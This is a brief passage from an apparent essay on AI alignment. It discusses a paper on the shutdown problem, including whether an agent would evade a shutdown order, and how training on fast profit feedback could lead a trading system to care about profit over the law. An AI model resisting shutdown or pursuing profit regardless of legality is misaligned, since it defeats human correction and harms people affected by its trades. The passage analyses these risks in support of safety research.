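*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that care about human preferences. A formal condition in the debate about shutdown requires an agent to be indifferent between a history in which it tries to evade an order and one in which it doesn't. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent, and an order to shut down would also give it evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. If so, an agent might accept shutdown without any gaps in its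 preferences, but only if its training had made it care about what people want.

Training may not favour such goals. The post about the trading system acknowledges that developers can measure profit every day, but courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. A system trained mainly on quick feedback could learn to care about profit and little else, and it would be no easier to exploit than one that also cared about the law.
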